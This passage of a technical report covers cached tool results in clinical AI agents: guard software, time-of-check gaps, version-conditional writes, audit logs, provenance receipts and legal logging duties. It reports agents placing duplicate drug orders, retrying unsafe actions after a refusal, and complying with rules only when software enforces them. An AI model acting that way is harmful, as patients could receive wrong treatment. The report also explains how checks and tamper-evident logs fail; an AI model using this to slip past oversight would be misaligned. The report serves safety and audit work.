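| Wrong patient | Another patient's results | Checks the patient and reads again | 104 |
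| Conflicting sources | A preliminary cached value that disagrees with the record | Keeps only finalised results from the record | 104 |
| Unclear write | A timeout that does not reveal whether the change went through | Compares the record before and after | 120 |

When an agent asks for laboratory results, MedGuard handles the request as follows:

1. It queries the authoritative record.
2. If the results run over several pages, it fetches all of them.
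3. It removes results for other patients or other tests.
4. It keeps only results whose status is final, amended or corrected.
5. It returns these in the order and number that the agent requested.

If a cache contained a preliminary potassium value of 3.1 and the record held a final value of 4.2, the agent would get 4.2. But MedGuard cannot add requirements the agent left out. If a task needs a value from the last 24 hours but the agent asks only for the latest value, MedGuard may return one from last week.

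The main measure is safe success, which requires three things at once:

```
safe success = the answer is correct
           AND the record contains every required change
           AND the record contains no forbidden change
```

An agent fails if it correctly reports low potassium but never places the required order, or if it places the order twice. Of these two failures, only the duplicate order counts as an "unsafe state", the researchers' term for a forbidden change.

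### How much the checks helped

On tasks that the same model had solved without faults, unguarded agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs with faults. MedGuard raised safe success on those tasks by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. The improvement was statistically clear in all nine configurations, which covered eight models. The table shows five of these configurations. Its first three columns of figures cover all tasks, and the last covers only those that the model could solve without faults.

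| Model | No faults | Faults, unguarded | Faults, with MedGuard | Gain on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 44.8% | 88.6% | 46.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 51.2% | 75.9% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.0% | 25.3% | 32.6% | 13.7 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 23.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 32.5 points |

Stale evidence and conflicting sources are the faults most relevant to a cache. Zhan and colleagues show the gain for each fault type only in a chart, as raw differences without uncertainty ranges, so the headline gains do not establish how well MedGuard handles these two.

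An experiment that removed parts of MedGuard gives better evidence. Without read verification, safe success across all faults fell by 6.5 points for Qwen3.5, 15.6 for Ministral-3-8B and 9.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. The faults that return wrong evidence (stale, wrong-patient and conflicting results) made up 35% of the runs, so the drop in those runs was probably larger than these averages. Removing the check on unclear writes lowered safe success by 4.8 to 7.4 points.

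When the software attached the authoritative results but left the agent to sort them out, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe success was 71.0%, compared with 70.0% with no help and 92.2% with MedGuard. With a written checklist for verifying patients, evidence and writes, it was 69.4%. The checklist raised Ministral's rate from 49.0% to 59.9%, but MedGuard raised it to 79.4%. Models often fail to use a current value they already have, and MedGuard removed the alternatives.

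### Where MedGuard failed

All the models were open and small, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Larger current models may need less help, or may use it better. The same team designed the faults and the guard. They also gave the guard an authoritative source to consult, but a real hospital may have no single source that is always right.

Completing more tasks did not always make records safer. In the 202 runs that had faults and required a change to the record, unsafe states fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma and from 36 to 13 for Qwen3.5. They rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, and also rose for two other configurations. One possible reason for the increases is that an agent that gets past a failed read has more chances to write something wrong.

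MedGuard was good at preventing one kind of duplicate, where an agent repeats a completed change because the reply timed out. No guarded model did this in 60 runs. With ordinary retries, Qwen3-8B made 51 duplicates. MedGuard recognises a completed change by looking for exactly one new matching record, which works only if the record appears immediately and nobody else is writing records at the same time.

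The researchers broke the first condition by briefly hiding a completed change from the check. All four models they tested then failed all 60 runs. When the check found no new record, MedGuard treated the change as not having happened and was designed to repeat it. When another program was writing at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard and 3 without it.

Checking can also interfere with ordinary work. With MedGuard, Qwen3.5's unsafe states fell from 12 to zero in a set of tasks based on outside data, but its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard replaced detailed error messages with a general one, so the model kept sending invalid requests and never made the required changes. A guard should give the reason when it rejects an unverified result.

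MedGuard's advantage over simple instructions was also uncertain on other data. The researchers asked four models 100 questions about 45 patients from a different source, testing each question with five faults. GPT-OSS-20B answered 133 of 500 correctly without help, 175 with a checklist and 187 with MedGuard. None of the four models did clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist, although this does not show that the two are equally good.

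### What the checks cost

In the main comparison, every model made more tool calls with MedGuard but processed 18% to 37% fewer tokens, presumably because an agent that gets a usable answer the first time uses less text to recover from errors. In a separate test with a limit of 12 calls per task, Qwen3.5's average rose from 2.68 calls to 3.26, while its tokens fell from 8,474 to 4,383. Three of the four models still gained 14 to 21 points under that limit, so their improvement did not depend on being allowed more calls.

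On the 100 outside questions, three models used slightly more tokens with MedGuard and one used 11% fewer. The researchers did not measure waiting time or monetary cost. An agent with slow, paid tools could take longer or cost more to run with MedGuard even when it uses fewer tokens.

### The gap between checking and acting

MedGuard can confirm that potassium is low, but the value may change before the order goes through:

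```
10:00:00  software reads potassium: 3.1, low
10:00:02  laboratory files a new value: 4.2, normal
10:00:05  agent orders the infusion
```

An agent may read something, such as a calendar, in one call and then make a later call that depends on it being unchanged. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 everyday agent tasks and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. When the researchers merged pairs of calls into single tools, the average gap in their Slack tasks fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to read one result before making the next call. Merging calls does not help if a doctor takes 20 minutes to approve an order, so the software then has to repeat the check after the approval.

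Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the danger using 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting access. When they forced a change between the check and the write, software that checked first made unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as software that did not check. When other programs made changes at random times, at most 0.2% of checked writes were unsafe, compared with 66% of unchecked writes in one of the busiest of those tests. Checking immediately before an action therefore removes most of the risk, but not all.

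### Writing only if nothing has changed

A version-conditional write closes the rest of the gap by making the record system itself do the final check. Suppose an agent wants to change an existing drug order:

```
read:   order 88 is at version 23
write:  change order 88 only if it is still at version 23
          still version 23   -> server saves the change
          any other version  -> server refuses
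```

In FHIR, the server sends a version label with each record, and the agent's software returns it in the `If-Match` field. HL7 leaves support for versions optional because many working systems lack it and their owners cannot easily add it. Each server publishes a statement of what it supports, so developers can check in advance. England's national record systems reject any update without a version, according to the NHS's *How resources are updated on Spine endpoints using the ReST API*. Google Cloud's *Prevent FHIR resource conflicts using ETags* describes the same protection in a commercial product, where the developer chooses whether to send the version.

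The software must record the version number itself rather than rely on the model to copy it into its request. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods. When asked to copy the number, Phi-4-mini got it wrong in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes another program had just updated the record to the version the model wrote by mistake, so the database accepted an unsafe change. This happened in 4.9% of decisions across three models, but never when the software supplied the number.

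A version check on one record does not detect changes in another. In FHIR, each laboratory result is normally a separate record. When the laboratory files a new potassium result of 4.2, the record holding the old 3.1 keeps its version, and so does any existing drug order. A version check on the old record would therefore find no change, even though its result is outdated. The agent has to search again for the latest result, and a newer one could still arrive between that search and the order.

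In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem using a refund that depended on both an order and a refund policy. They changed the policy after the check. A system that compared only the order's version issued the refund in all 100 repetitions, while one that compared both versions refused it every time. A hospital could get similar protection if the laboratory and the ordering system shared a counter for each patient. The laboratory would increase the counter with every new result, and the ordering system would accept an order only if the counter had not changed since the results were checked. Few hospitals could add this without changing both systems.

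Version checks can also be too strict. In the database tests, they blocked 80% of the harmless changes. The alternative is to write only if certain facts still hold, for example that the latest potassium is below 3.5 and nobody has already ordered an infusion. This blocked none of the harmless changes and all of the unsafe ones that its conditions covered. But it missed all five dangers that the conditions left out, such as an expired approval, while the version check caught three of them.

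Lyu and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing answer by sorting changes into four outcomes. The table gives their refund example beside a hospital equivalent.

| Outcome | Refund of £80 | Potassium infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | The refund limit falls from £100 to £90 | Potassium changes from 3.1 to 3.0 |
| Refresh a detail | The customer's display name changes | The patient moves to another bed |
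| Plan again | Staff find that the item is not defective | Potassium returns to 4.2 |
| Block the action | Another worker has already paid the refund | Another doctor has already ordered the infusion |

One research team's software keeps a list of the conditions that justify an action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. In tests with interrupted tasks, it checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, compared with 6.0 for a full check. The list has to be complete. When the researchers randomly removed the only link to a critical fact in 5% of cases, the software wrongly allowed about 5% of unsafe actions. *REVISE* (2026) describes a related design that holds back the effects of tool calls until a final check succeeds.

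An agent needs to know why its action was refused. When Zheng and colleagues told agents only that a version had changed and gave them a possibly outdated copy of the data, the agents retried the unsafe action in 48.2% of cases. They retried it in 1.6% of cases when the message included the failed condition and its current value.

### Choosing what to check again

The break-even rule for reusing a result also works for a single check:

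```
check if:  chance that the finding is wrong × loss the check would prevent
           > cost of the check
```

A stored finding is more likely to be wrong the older it is and the faster the data change. The loss from an error depends on the stakes of the next action and on whether anyone can reverse it. In the invented examples below, a check costs 5 cents, potassium changes once a day on average and the drug reference page changes twice a year.

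| Next action | Age of the evidence | Chance that it has changed | Average loss if it has | Expected loss | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort patients for a doctor to review | Potassium, 2 hours | 8% | $0.10 | 0.8 cents | No |
| Draft a note for a doctor to correct | Potassium, 6 hours | 22% | $2 | 44 cents | Yes |
| Order an infusion | Potassium, 5 minutes | 0.35% | $20 | 7 cents | Yes |
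| Quote a drug reference page | Page, 1 day | 0.55% | $5 | 2.7 cents | No |

The infusion needs a check even though its evidence is the newest, because nobody can take back a drug that has entered the patient's blood. A hospital cannot price such injuries to the cent, so a fixed policy is safer than a calculation for each order:

- **Before an action that could seriously harm a patient or that nobody can undo,** the software reads the source again, whatever the age of the stored value. It confirms the patient, test, time and status, and recomputes anything derived from the value.
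- **Before an action that staff can easily reverse,** it checks any evidence older than a set limit. It also checks if something has happened to the patient since, such as an operation.
- **While the agent is only reading or drafting,** it can use stored results, provided that each keeps its date.
- **If a check is expensive,** as with a new blood sample or an expert's review, cheaper checks come first. A disagreement or an implausible value then justifies the expense.

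Software should enforce this policy, because models do not reliably follow such rules. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that checks each proposed tool call against written rules, such as "identify the customer before opening an order", before running the call. In simulated shop and airline tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both models also completed slightly more tasks. The system guarantees only that calls follow the written rules. A lookup answered from the cache would satisfy a rule that an agent must look up potassium before ordering an infusion, so the rule must also require a new read.

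### Whether checking cancels the savings

An agent's software can call tools again to check only the stored results that lead directly to a risky action. Checking every stored result this way would make the cache pointless, and most results in a long analysis do not lead directly to such an action. Suppose an agent needs 40 tool results and gets 15 from the cache, and three of those 15 determine a drug order. If the software checks those three again, it still avoids 12 calls and keeps 80% of the original saving, assuming all calls cost the same.

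Checking a stored finding can also take less work than repeating the calculations that depend on it. For example, the software can look up the current laboratory value and reuse a long calculation if the value has not changed. In *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared methods for updating a four-stage analysis in 24 constructed cases. Rebuilding everything took 96 stage runs. A method that compared the content of the inputs took 45 runs and handled all 24 cases correctly, while a common tool that mainly compares file dates took 47 and handled 18 correctly.

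The method that compared content also checked whether each result's approval was still valid. A hospital can change its guideline without changing a dose, and the pharmacist's approval of that dose then still refers to the old version.

Checking a stored finding saves no time if the check takes as long as the work it replaces. Liu and colleagues looked at 36 completed language-model reviews, which took a median of about 12 minutes. If a check had made the review unnecessary, a one-minute check would have saved time in all 36 cases, and a 15-minute check in only four.

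Unnecessary checks can also make an agent less successful, as the earlier test of refreshing current observations showed.

The objection is right for some tools. In the earlier creatinine example, a cache saves almost nothing if the software has to query the laboratory before every decision.

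## What an auditor can reconstruct when results come from a cache

Checks before an action will not catch every error, so someone may later have to work out what went wrong. Suppose the patient in the enoxaparin case bled after two days on twice the recommended dose, and six months later the hospital asks an auditor how the agent arrived at it. The auditor has five questions:

- **What did the agent see?** This means the exact text that reached the model, which may be shorter than what the tool returned.
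- **When was it true?** The time of the blood sample matters here, not just the time the software fetched the result.
- **Where did it come from?** The answer should identify the tool, the source system and the version of the record.
- **Who had access to it?** The hospital has to account for the people and programs that read a patient's data.
- **Which conclusions rest on it?** Some of them may still be in use.

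An auditor can answer these questions from the record of the result's provenance. Caching can help preserve that record, but it can also leave gaps in it that are hard to notice.

### What a stored result preserves

If the laboratory later corrects Monday's creatinine from 1.0 to 1.4, an auditor who opens the patient's record may find only 1.4 and conclude that the agent misread it. A saved copy of the original result shows that the agent received 1.0. Saved copies of drug reference pages likewise show which version the agent received, since publishers can revise those pages at any time. The auditor can also rerun the analysis on the saved results.

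*MedOpenClaw and MedFlow-Bench* (2026) describes a medical system built for this kind of reconstruction. It lets a model operate the software that doctors use to view scans and tissue slides. The system logs every action's arguments, the state of the viewer and any files produced, so an auditor can see which images the model opened before it answered. TissueLab's stored results serve a similar purpose.

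The accompanying benchmark shows that an auditor who sees only a model's answers cannot tell which ones have sound evidence behind them. On lung scans, GPT-5.5 scored 0.55 out of 1 for its answers but 0.03 when an answer counted only if the model also identified the correct image evidence. On brain tumour scans, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.73 either way.

### Where evidence goes missing

In a log that does not mark cache hits, an old value looks like the result of a new query. For example, a log might show three creatinine lookups on Tuesday, each returning 1.0. If all three reached the laboratory system, they are evidence that it reported 1.0 at three different times, but if two were cache hits, the log contains evidence for only one of those times. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns of a related problem in log viewers, where collapsing repeated tool output makes the log easier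 to read but may remove the evidence under dispute.

The auditor can sometimes use the source system's log to identify a cache hit that the agent's log doesn't mark. If the agent's log shows a lookup at 9:30 but the laboratory system's log shows a query at 9:00 and none at 9:30, the later lookup was probably a hit. This works only if the laboratory system logs every read, still has the entries and has a clock that matches the agent's. Otherwise the auditor has only the cache's settings to go on. With a one-hour time to live, a value used at 9:30 could have come from the laboratory at any time since 8:30. If the laboratory filed a new value at 9:20, the auditor could not tell whether the cache returned an old result or the laboratory system was slow to release the new one.

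Caches also destroy evidence in normal operation. The simple cache described at the start overwrites a stored result when the tool runs again. A full cache usually drops the results that have gone unused the longest, which after six months would include almost everything the auditor wants. The software therefore has to copy each new result to a separate log when it arrives.

A reused result may also leave no entry in the source system's access log. Suppose one doctor's agent fetches a patient's HIV test result, and the cache then gives it to the agents of three colleagues who also have permission to see it. The record system logs one access instead of four, so if the patient asks who has seen the result, a list drawn from that log would omit the three colleagues. This example is an inference from how caches work, not a documented incident. A cache that checks with the source before each reuse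 would leave some trace there, though perhaps under the software's name rather than the doctor's.

### Two records of the same lookup

The enoxaparin case, with one detail changed, shows what a log needs. Instead of relying on its note, the agent looks up creatinine again on Wednesday. The cache's time to live was carelessly set to 72 hours, so it returns Monday's 1.0, although the laboratory filed 2.5 at 6:40 on Wednesday morning. The table shows two possible log records of this lookup.

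| Field | Inadequate record | Adequate record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and arguments | `get_latest_lab`, patient 42, creatinine | `get_latest_lab`, patient 42, creatinine |
| Result | 1.0 mg/dL | 1.0 mg/dL, status "final" |
| Observation time | Missing | Monday 8:00, when a nurse took the sample |
| Retrieval time | Missing | Monday 10:02 |
| Time of use | Wednesday 11:15 | Wednesday 11:15 |
| Source version | Missing | Laboratory record 8817, version 1 |
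| Cache key | Missing | `5e1c…`, with the tool version it covers |
| Hit or miss | Missing | Hit, 49 hours after retrieval |
| Content hash | Missing | SHA-256, `9b04…` |
| Checks made | Missing | Patient and test confirmed; source not read again |
| Requested by | Missing | Agent run 311, for the ward doctor |
| Dependent findings | Missing | Clearance of 70; enoxaparin every 12 hours; Wednesday's summary |

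Everything in the inadequate record is true, but its only timestamp is Wednesday at 11:15, so the auditor would probably conclude that the laboratory was still reporting 1.0 then. The investigation would then focus on the laboratory, and the cache would keep serving three-day-old values to other patients' doctors.

The adequate record shows the fault in a few lines. The software had fetched the value 49 hours earlier, and nobody had read the source since. The auditor can compare those times with the laboratory's filing time of 6:40 and see that a new query would have returned 2.5. If software like MedGuard had checked the value, the same field would show what it had confirmed.

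The software cannot fill in the dependent findings at 11:15, because the agent has not produced them yet. Each later finding should include the identifiers of its inputs, so that the software can build the list by following those links in reverse. Execution lineage provides such links for steps that a developer has declared. The record of a hit can likewise point to the record of the original retrieval, so the software does not have to store the laboratory's full reply with every hit.

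Links added later should go in new entries so that old records stay unchanged. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent security system that only adds entries to its record, including entries for calls it blocked or cancelled. Another program can then recheck a decision without rerunning the agent.

Developers also have to choose how much to put in one record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording who or what acted, the inputs, the intended action, the tool request and the response. By its account, a single record that covers a plan, three tool calls, an edit and a check is too coarse to show which part caused a problem. Recording every fragment of text the model produces makes each decision hard to find among thousands of events. For a cache, one record per lookup is about right.

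### Linking conclusions to their sources

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. It has three basic parts. An entity is a thing, such as a laboratory value or a written summary. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a query or a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity, so the term covers the ward doctor as well as the AI agent. Part of the enoxaparin case would look like this:

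```
Monday's query           generated      creatinine 1.0
Wednesday's calculation  used           creatinine 1.0
Wednesday's calculation  generated      clearance 70
clearance 70             derived from   creatinine 1.0
Wednesday's calculation  associated with  the hospital's AI agent
```

In PROV's terms, a query generates a new entity on a cache miss, while on a hit a later step uses an entity that an earlier query generated. The inadequate record does not mark the hit, so it reads as if the software had obtained a new laboratory result on Wednesday.

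*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, extends PROV to AI agents. It defines nine relations between the parts of a run. Several, such as "use", "generate" and "derive", come from PROV. Two have no counterpart there: "support" and "contradict", which record whether the content of one item justifies or conflicts with another. An agent can act on a false memory that supports nothing, so a record of what influenced a decision does not by itself show what justified it.

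The survey also separates links by how anyone came to know about them, which determines how far an auditor can trust them.

| Link in the enoxaparin case | How it is known | Term in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator read a creatinine of 1.0 | The software recorded it | Instrumented |
| The model chose the dose because of that value | Someone judged it afterwards or tested it | Inferred |
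| "Enoxaparin dose checked against kidney function" | The agent wrote it | Declared |

A link that has to be inferred from the logs remains an inference even if the logging is more detailed. To find out whether the dose depended on creatinine, someone has to change the creatinine value, rerun that step and see whether the dose changes. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who want an auditable agent keep ordinary step-by-step logs and spend the rest of the budget on tools for such reruns and on a consistent method for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

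Testing links this way takes at least 20 reruns for a summary built on 20 values, and more if the model's output varies. It can also miss a cause. If either of two inputs alone would have led the agent to the same dose, changing only one of them doesn't change the dose, even though both supported it.

It takes less work to look for contradictions within the record, such as a result that the agent used after the software had marked it invalid. The survey calls this temporal consistency and notes that checking it needs no outside information about the right answer. A hospital could run this check on every log each night, but it would not catch the error in the enoxaparin case unless the log also showed when the laboratory filed the new value.

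Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the whole chain from source to conclusion. None of the memory systems they reviewed fully supported checking stored items against evidence. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person coded them independently, so the survey may have missed systems that do better.

### Replay and re-execution

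An auditor can repeat an analysis by replay, which reruns it on the recorded tool results, or by re-execution, which calls the tools again. The table shows what the auditor would get from each in the enoxaparin case, assuming the agent applies the dosing rule correctly each time and the patient's kidneys have since recovered.

| What the auditor runs | Creatinine | Clearance | Proposed dose |
|---|---|---|---|
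| Replay with the recorded value | 1.0 | 70 | 72 mg every 12 hours |
| Replay with Wednesday's true value | 2.5 | 28 | 72 mg once a day |
| Re-execution six months later | 1.1 | 64 | 72 mg every 12 hours |

The first replay shows that the agent calculated the dose correctly from the recorded inputs, but not that those inputs were right. Replacing the outdated creatinine value in the second replay shows that it changed the dose.

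Re-execution gives the most misleading answer here. It produces the same dose as the agent did, which looks like confirmation, but the doses match only because the patient has recovered. If his kidneys had got worse after Wednesday, re-execution would have given a different dose even if the agent's had been right that day. Re-execution is more useful for analysing data that should not have changed, such as last year's records, because a different result suggests that someone has altered the data, the model or the tools.

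Re-execution also has to bypass the cache. Otherwise, some results will be new and others old, and the auditor will be mixing the two methods without knowing it. In both methods, the software must block real actions, or the audit could place another drug order.

Replay can also fail because a language model may respond differently to the same text and make a tool call that is not in the recording. The software should then stop and report the difference, since fetching a live value would mix Wednesday's data with today's. Ordinary code avoids this problem, which is another reason to have a program calculate the clearance.

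To make a replay as close as possible to the original run, the log has to identify the model and its settings. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in engineered systems. For every run, the tool writes a file with the software version, the model, the setting that controls randomness, the random seed and hashes of the main inputs. The researchers had reason to record these details, because an apparent improvement in one of their early experiments disappeared when they repeated it under deterministic settings. Even with a complete file, an auditor cannot replay the run once the provider has withdrawn the model, and may have to rely on the recorded outputs.

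Some researchers use "replay" to mean a check that does not rerun the agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, test whether the parts of a saved record are still consistent with each other. This check took 1.31 milliseconds per run, while rerunning the agent on the same fixed documents took 16.88 seconds. A hospital could run the quick check on every record and keep full replays for disputed cases.

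### What a hash shows

A content hash is a short fingerprint of a result, like the one a cache computes for its keys. If the software hashed Monday's laboratory result when it arrived, the auditor can hash the saved copy and compare the two hashes. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, a match shows that the saved copy is identical to the content originally hashed.

A matching hash does not show that the creatinine value was correct, still current on Wednesday or from the right patient. It also does not show that the model used the value. It offers little protection against someone who can edit the log, because that person can change the result and replace the hash. The hospital can make this harder by sending the hashes to an independent organisation as it creates them.

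Separate hashes leave a further gap. A genuine laboratory result and a genuine summary could both pass their checks, even though someone had attached the result to the wrong summary. Hu and colleagues address this with what they call receipts. A receipt contains a hash computed from several things together:

- the claim and its exact position in the agent's output
- the passage of the source that the agent cites for it
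- the sequence of steps that led to the claim
- the version of the source and the access permissions at the time

Altering or swapping any of these changes the combined hash. In the enoxaparin case, a receipt for "kidney function adequate" would be tied to Monday's version of the laboratory record, so nobody could later present it as based on Wednesday's result.

The researchers tested the design by swapping parts between genuine records. Receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When the swapped part was the claim, receipts exposed 99% of cases, compared with 18% for a citation with a separate log and 23% when the citation and log shared a run number. The same team designed the swaps and the defence, but the comparison is a good reason to bind the parts together instead of hashing each one alone.

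A receipt shows where a claim came from, but the claim can still be false. In one test, the agent gave the title of the top-ranked document as its answer. All 128 records passed every integrity check, although only about 8% of the answers were right by the researchers' rough measure. In another test, the system rejected all 144 tampered records but accepted all 16 claims that shared words with their source without being supported by it. A stricter test of support, which looks for conflicts such as different numbers, reduced wrongly accepted claims from 32% to 7% on a separate set.

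The method also depends on the recording software being trustworthy and working correctly, because the software computes the hash only after the agent has answered. If it labels a cache hit as a new query, the receipt will preserve the wrong label.

Few agent systems seem to protect their logs against later changes. Wang and colleagues report that the descriptions of the logging and provenance systems they reviewed mention no signatures or other such protection. Without it, an auditor can trust a log only as much as the party that holds it. After a patient is injured, that party may be the hospital or the company that sold it the agent.

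### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation.

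This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and set new dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 12 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An agent that recommends drug doses may count as a medical device and fall under the later date, while one that only drafts letters may not be high-risk. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

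Article 12 does not mention cached results. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the database searched. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, presents similar items as minimum requirements for all high-risk systems, but the article's text does not support this. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data other systems should record. A regulator could reasonably argue that a log that does not mark cache hits fails to identify risks, but the article does not state this as a rule.

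The BAUER GROUP guide also states that Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months. A complaint about a drug dose could easily arrive later than that, so a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might have nothing left to examine.

In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA already applies to most healthcare providers and to companies that handle patient data for them. Its one-sentence standard on audit controls requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems" holding or using electronic health information (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). d3rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))*, a summary checked against the official text in May 2026, notes that the rule does not specify which events to log or what to retain.

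HIPAA's standard does not mention caches either, but a cache that holds laboratory results is itself a system containing health information. We can infer from the standard's wording that the hospital should probably be able to record and examine reads from the cache as well as from the main record. If so, the three colleagues who saw the HIV test through the cache would belong in an audit log.

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is more specific but covers less. It applies to electronic records that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require, such as many drug trial records, but not to ordinary hospital care as such. Among other things, it requires secure, time-stamped audit trails that show when people create, change or delete these records. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, and the organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

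Part 11, the FDA's regulation on electronic records, has no rule on cached results. A cache hit might not need its own audit entry, because reading a stored value does not create, change or delete a record. A hospital or research team that wants to know which results came from a cache will therefore have to set its own rule for recording this. Overwriting a cached laboratory value could still break the regulation if that copy is the only evidence for a decision the FDA requires researchers to document, such as an agent's decision that a patient qualifies for a drug trial.

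### Keeping evidence while limiting patient data

A good log also duplicates sensitive data. The adequate record above contains a laboratory value, a patient number and a link to a drug order, and a long analysis could produce hundreds of such records. Anyone who steals the log gets the patient's history without breaking into the record system. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also require organisations to limit the personal data they hold and how long they keep it. Hu and colleagues warn that receipts can retain sensitive text, and call for access controls, data minimisation and limits on retention.

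One option is to keep only hashes. The hazard-analysis tool built by Tetteh and colleagues does this by default and saves the full text of prompts and responses only on request. A hash takes little space and does not show the original content. But if the laboratory later overwrites Monday's 1.0, the auditor cannot read the old value from its hash or use that value in a replay.

Hashes protect the privacy of short results less than they appear to. If the software hashes only the creatinine value, and laboratories report it in steps of 0.1 up to 20, there are just 200 possibilities. A thief could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and find the match. An auditor could recover the value in the same way. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents outsiders from guessing the value this way, but an auditor with the key still can.

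A better approach may be to follow PACE, which stores each input to a tool call as either a full copy or a reference to a fixed version of the source, and refuses the call if it can do neither. A hospital could apply the same rule to results. If the laboratory system keeps every version of a record, the log needs only the version number and a hash, and the patient's data stay in one place. If the system overwrites old values, the log needs a copy of the result.

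The hospital can also keep different records for different periods. Results behind a drug order could stay in the log as long as the order stays in the patient's record, while results that the agent only read while drafting a letter could be deleted much sooner. Storing each item in its own field makes this easier, because software can remove the laboratory value and leave the times, the version number and whether the cache lookup was a hit or a miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that structured logs improve privacy controls because they make sensitive fields identifiable.

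A deletion should leave a record of its date and the rule that required it. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no creatinine value for Wednesday cannot tell whether the hospital deleted it on schedule, someone removed it after the complaint, or the agent never looked it up.
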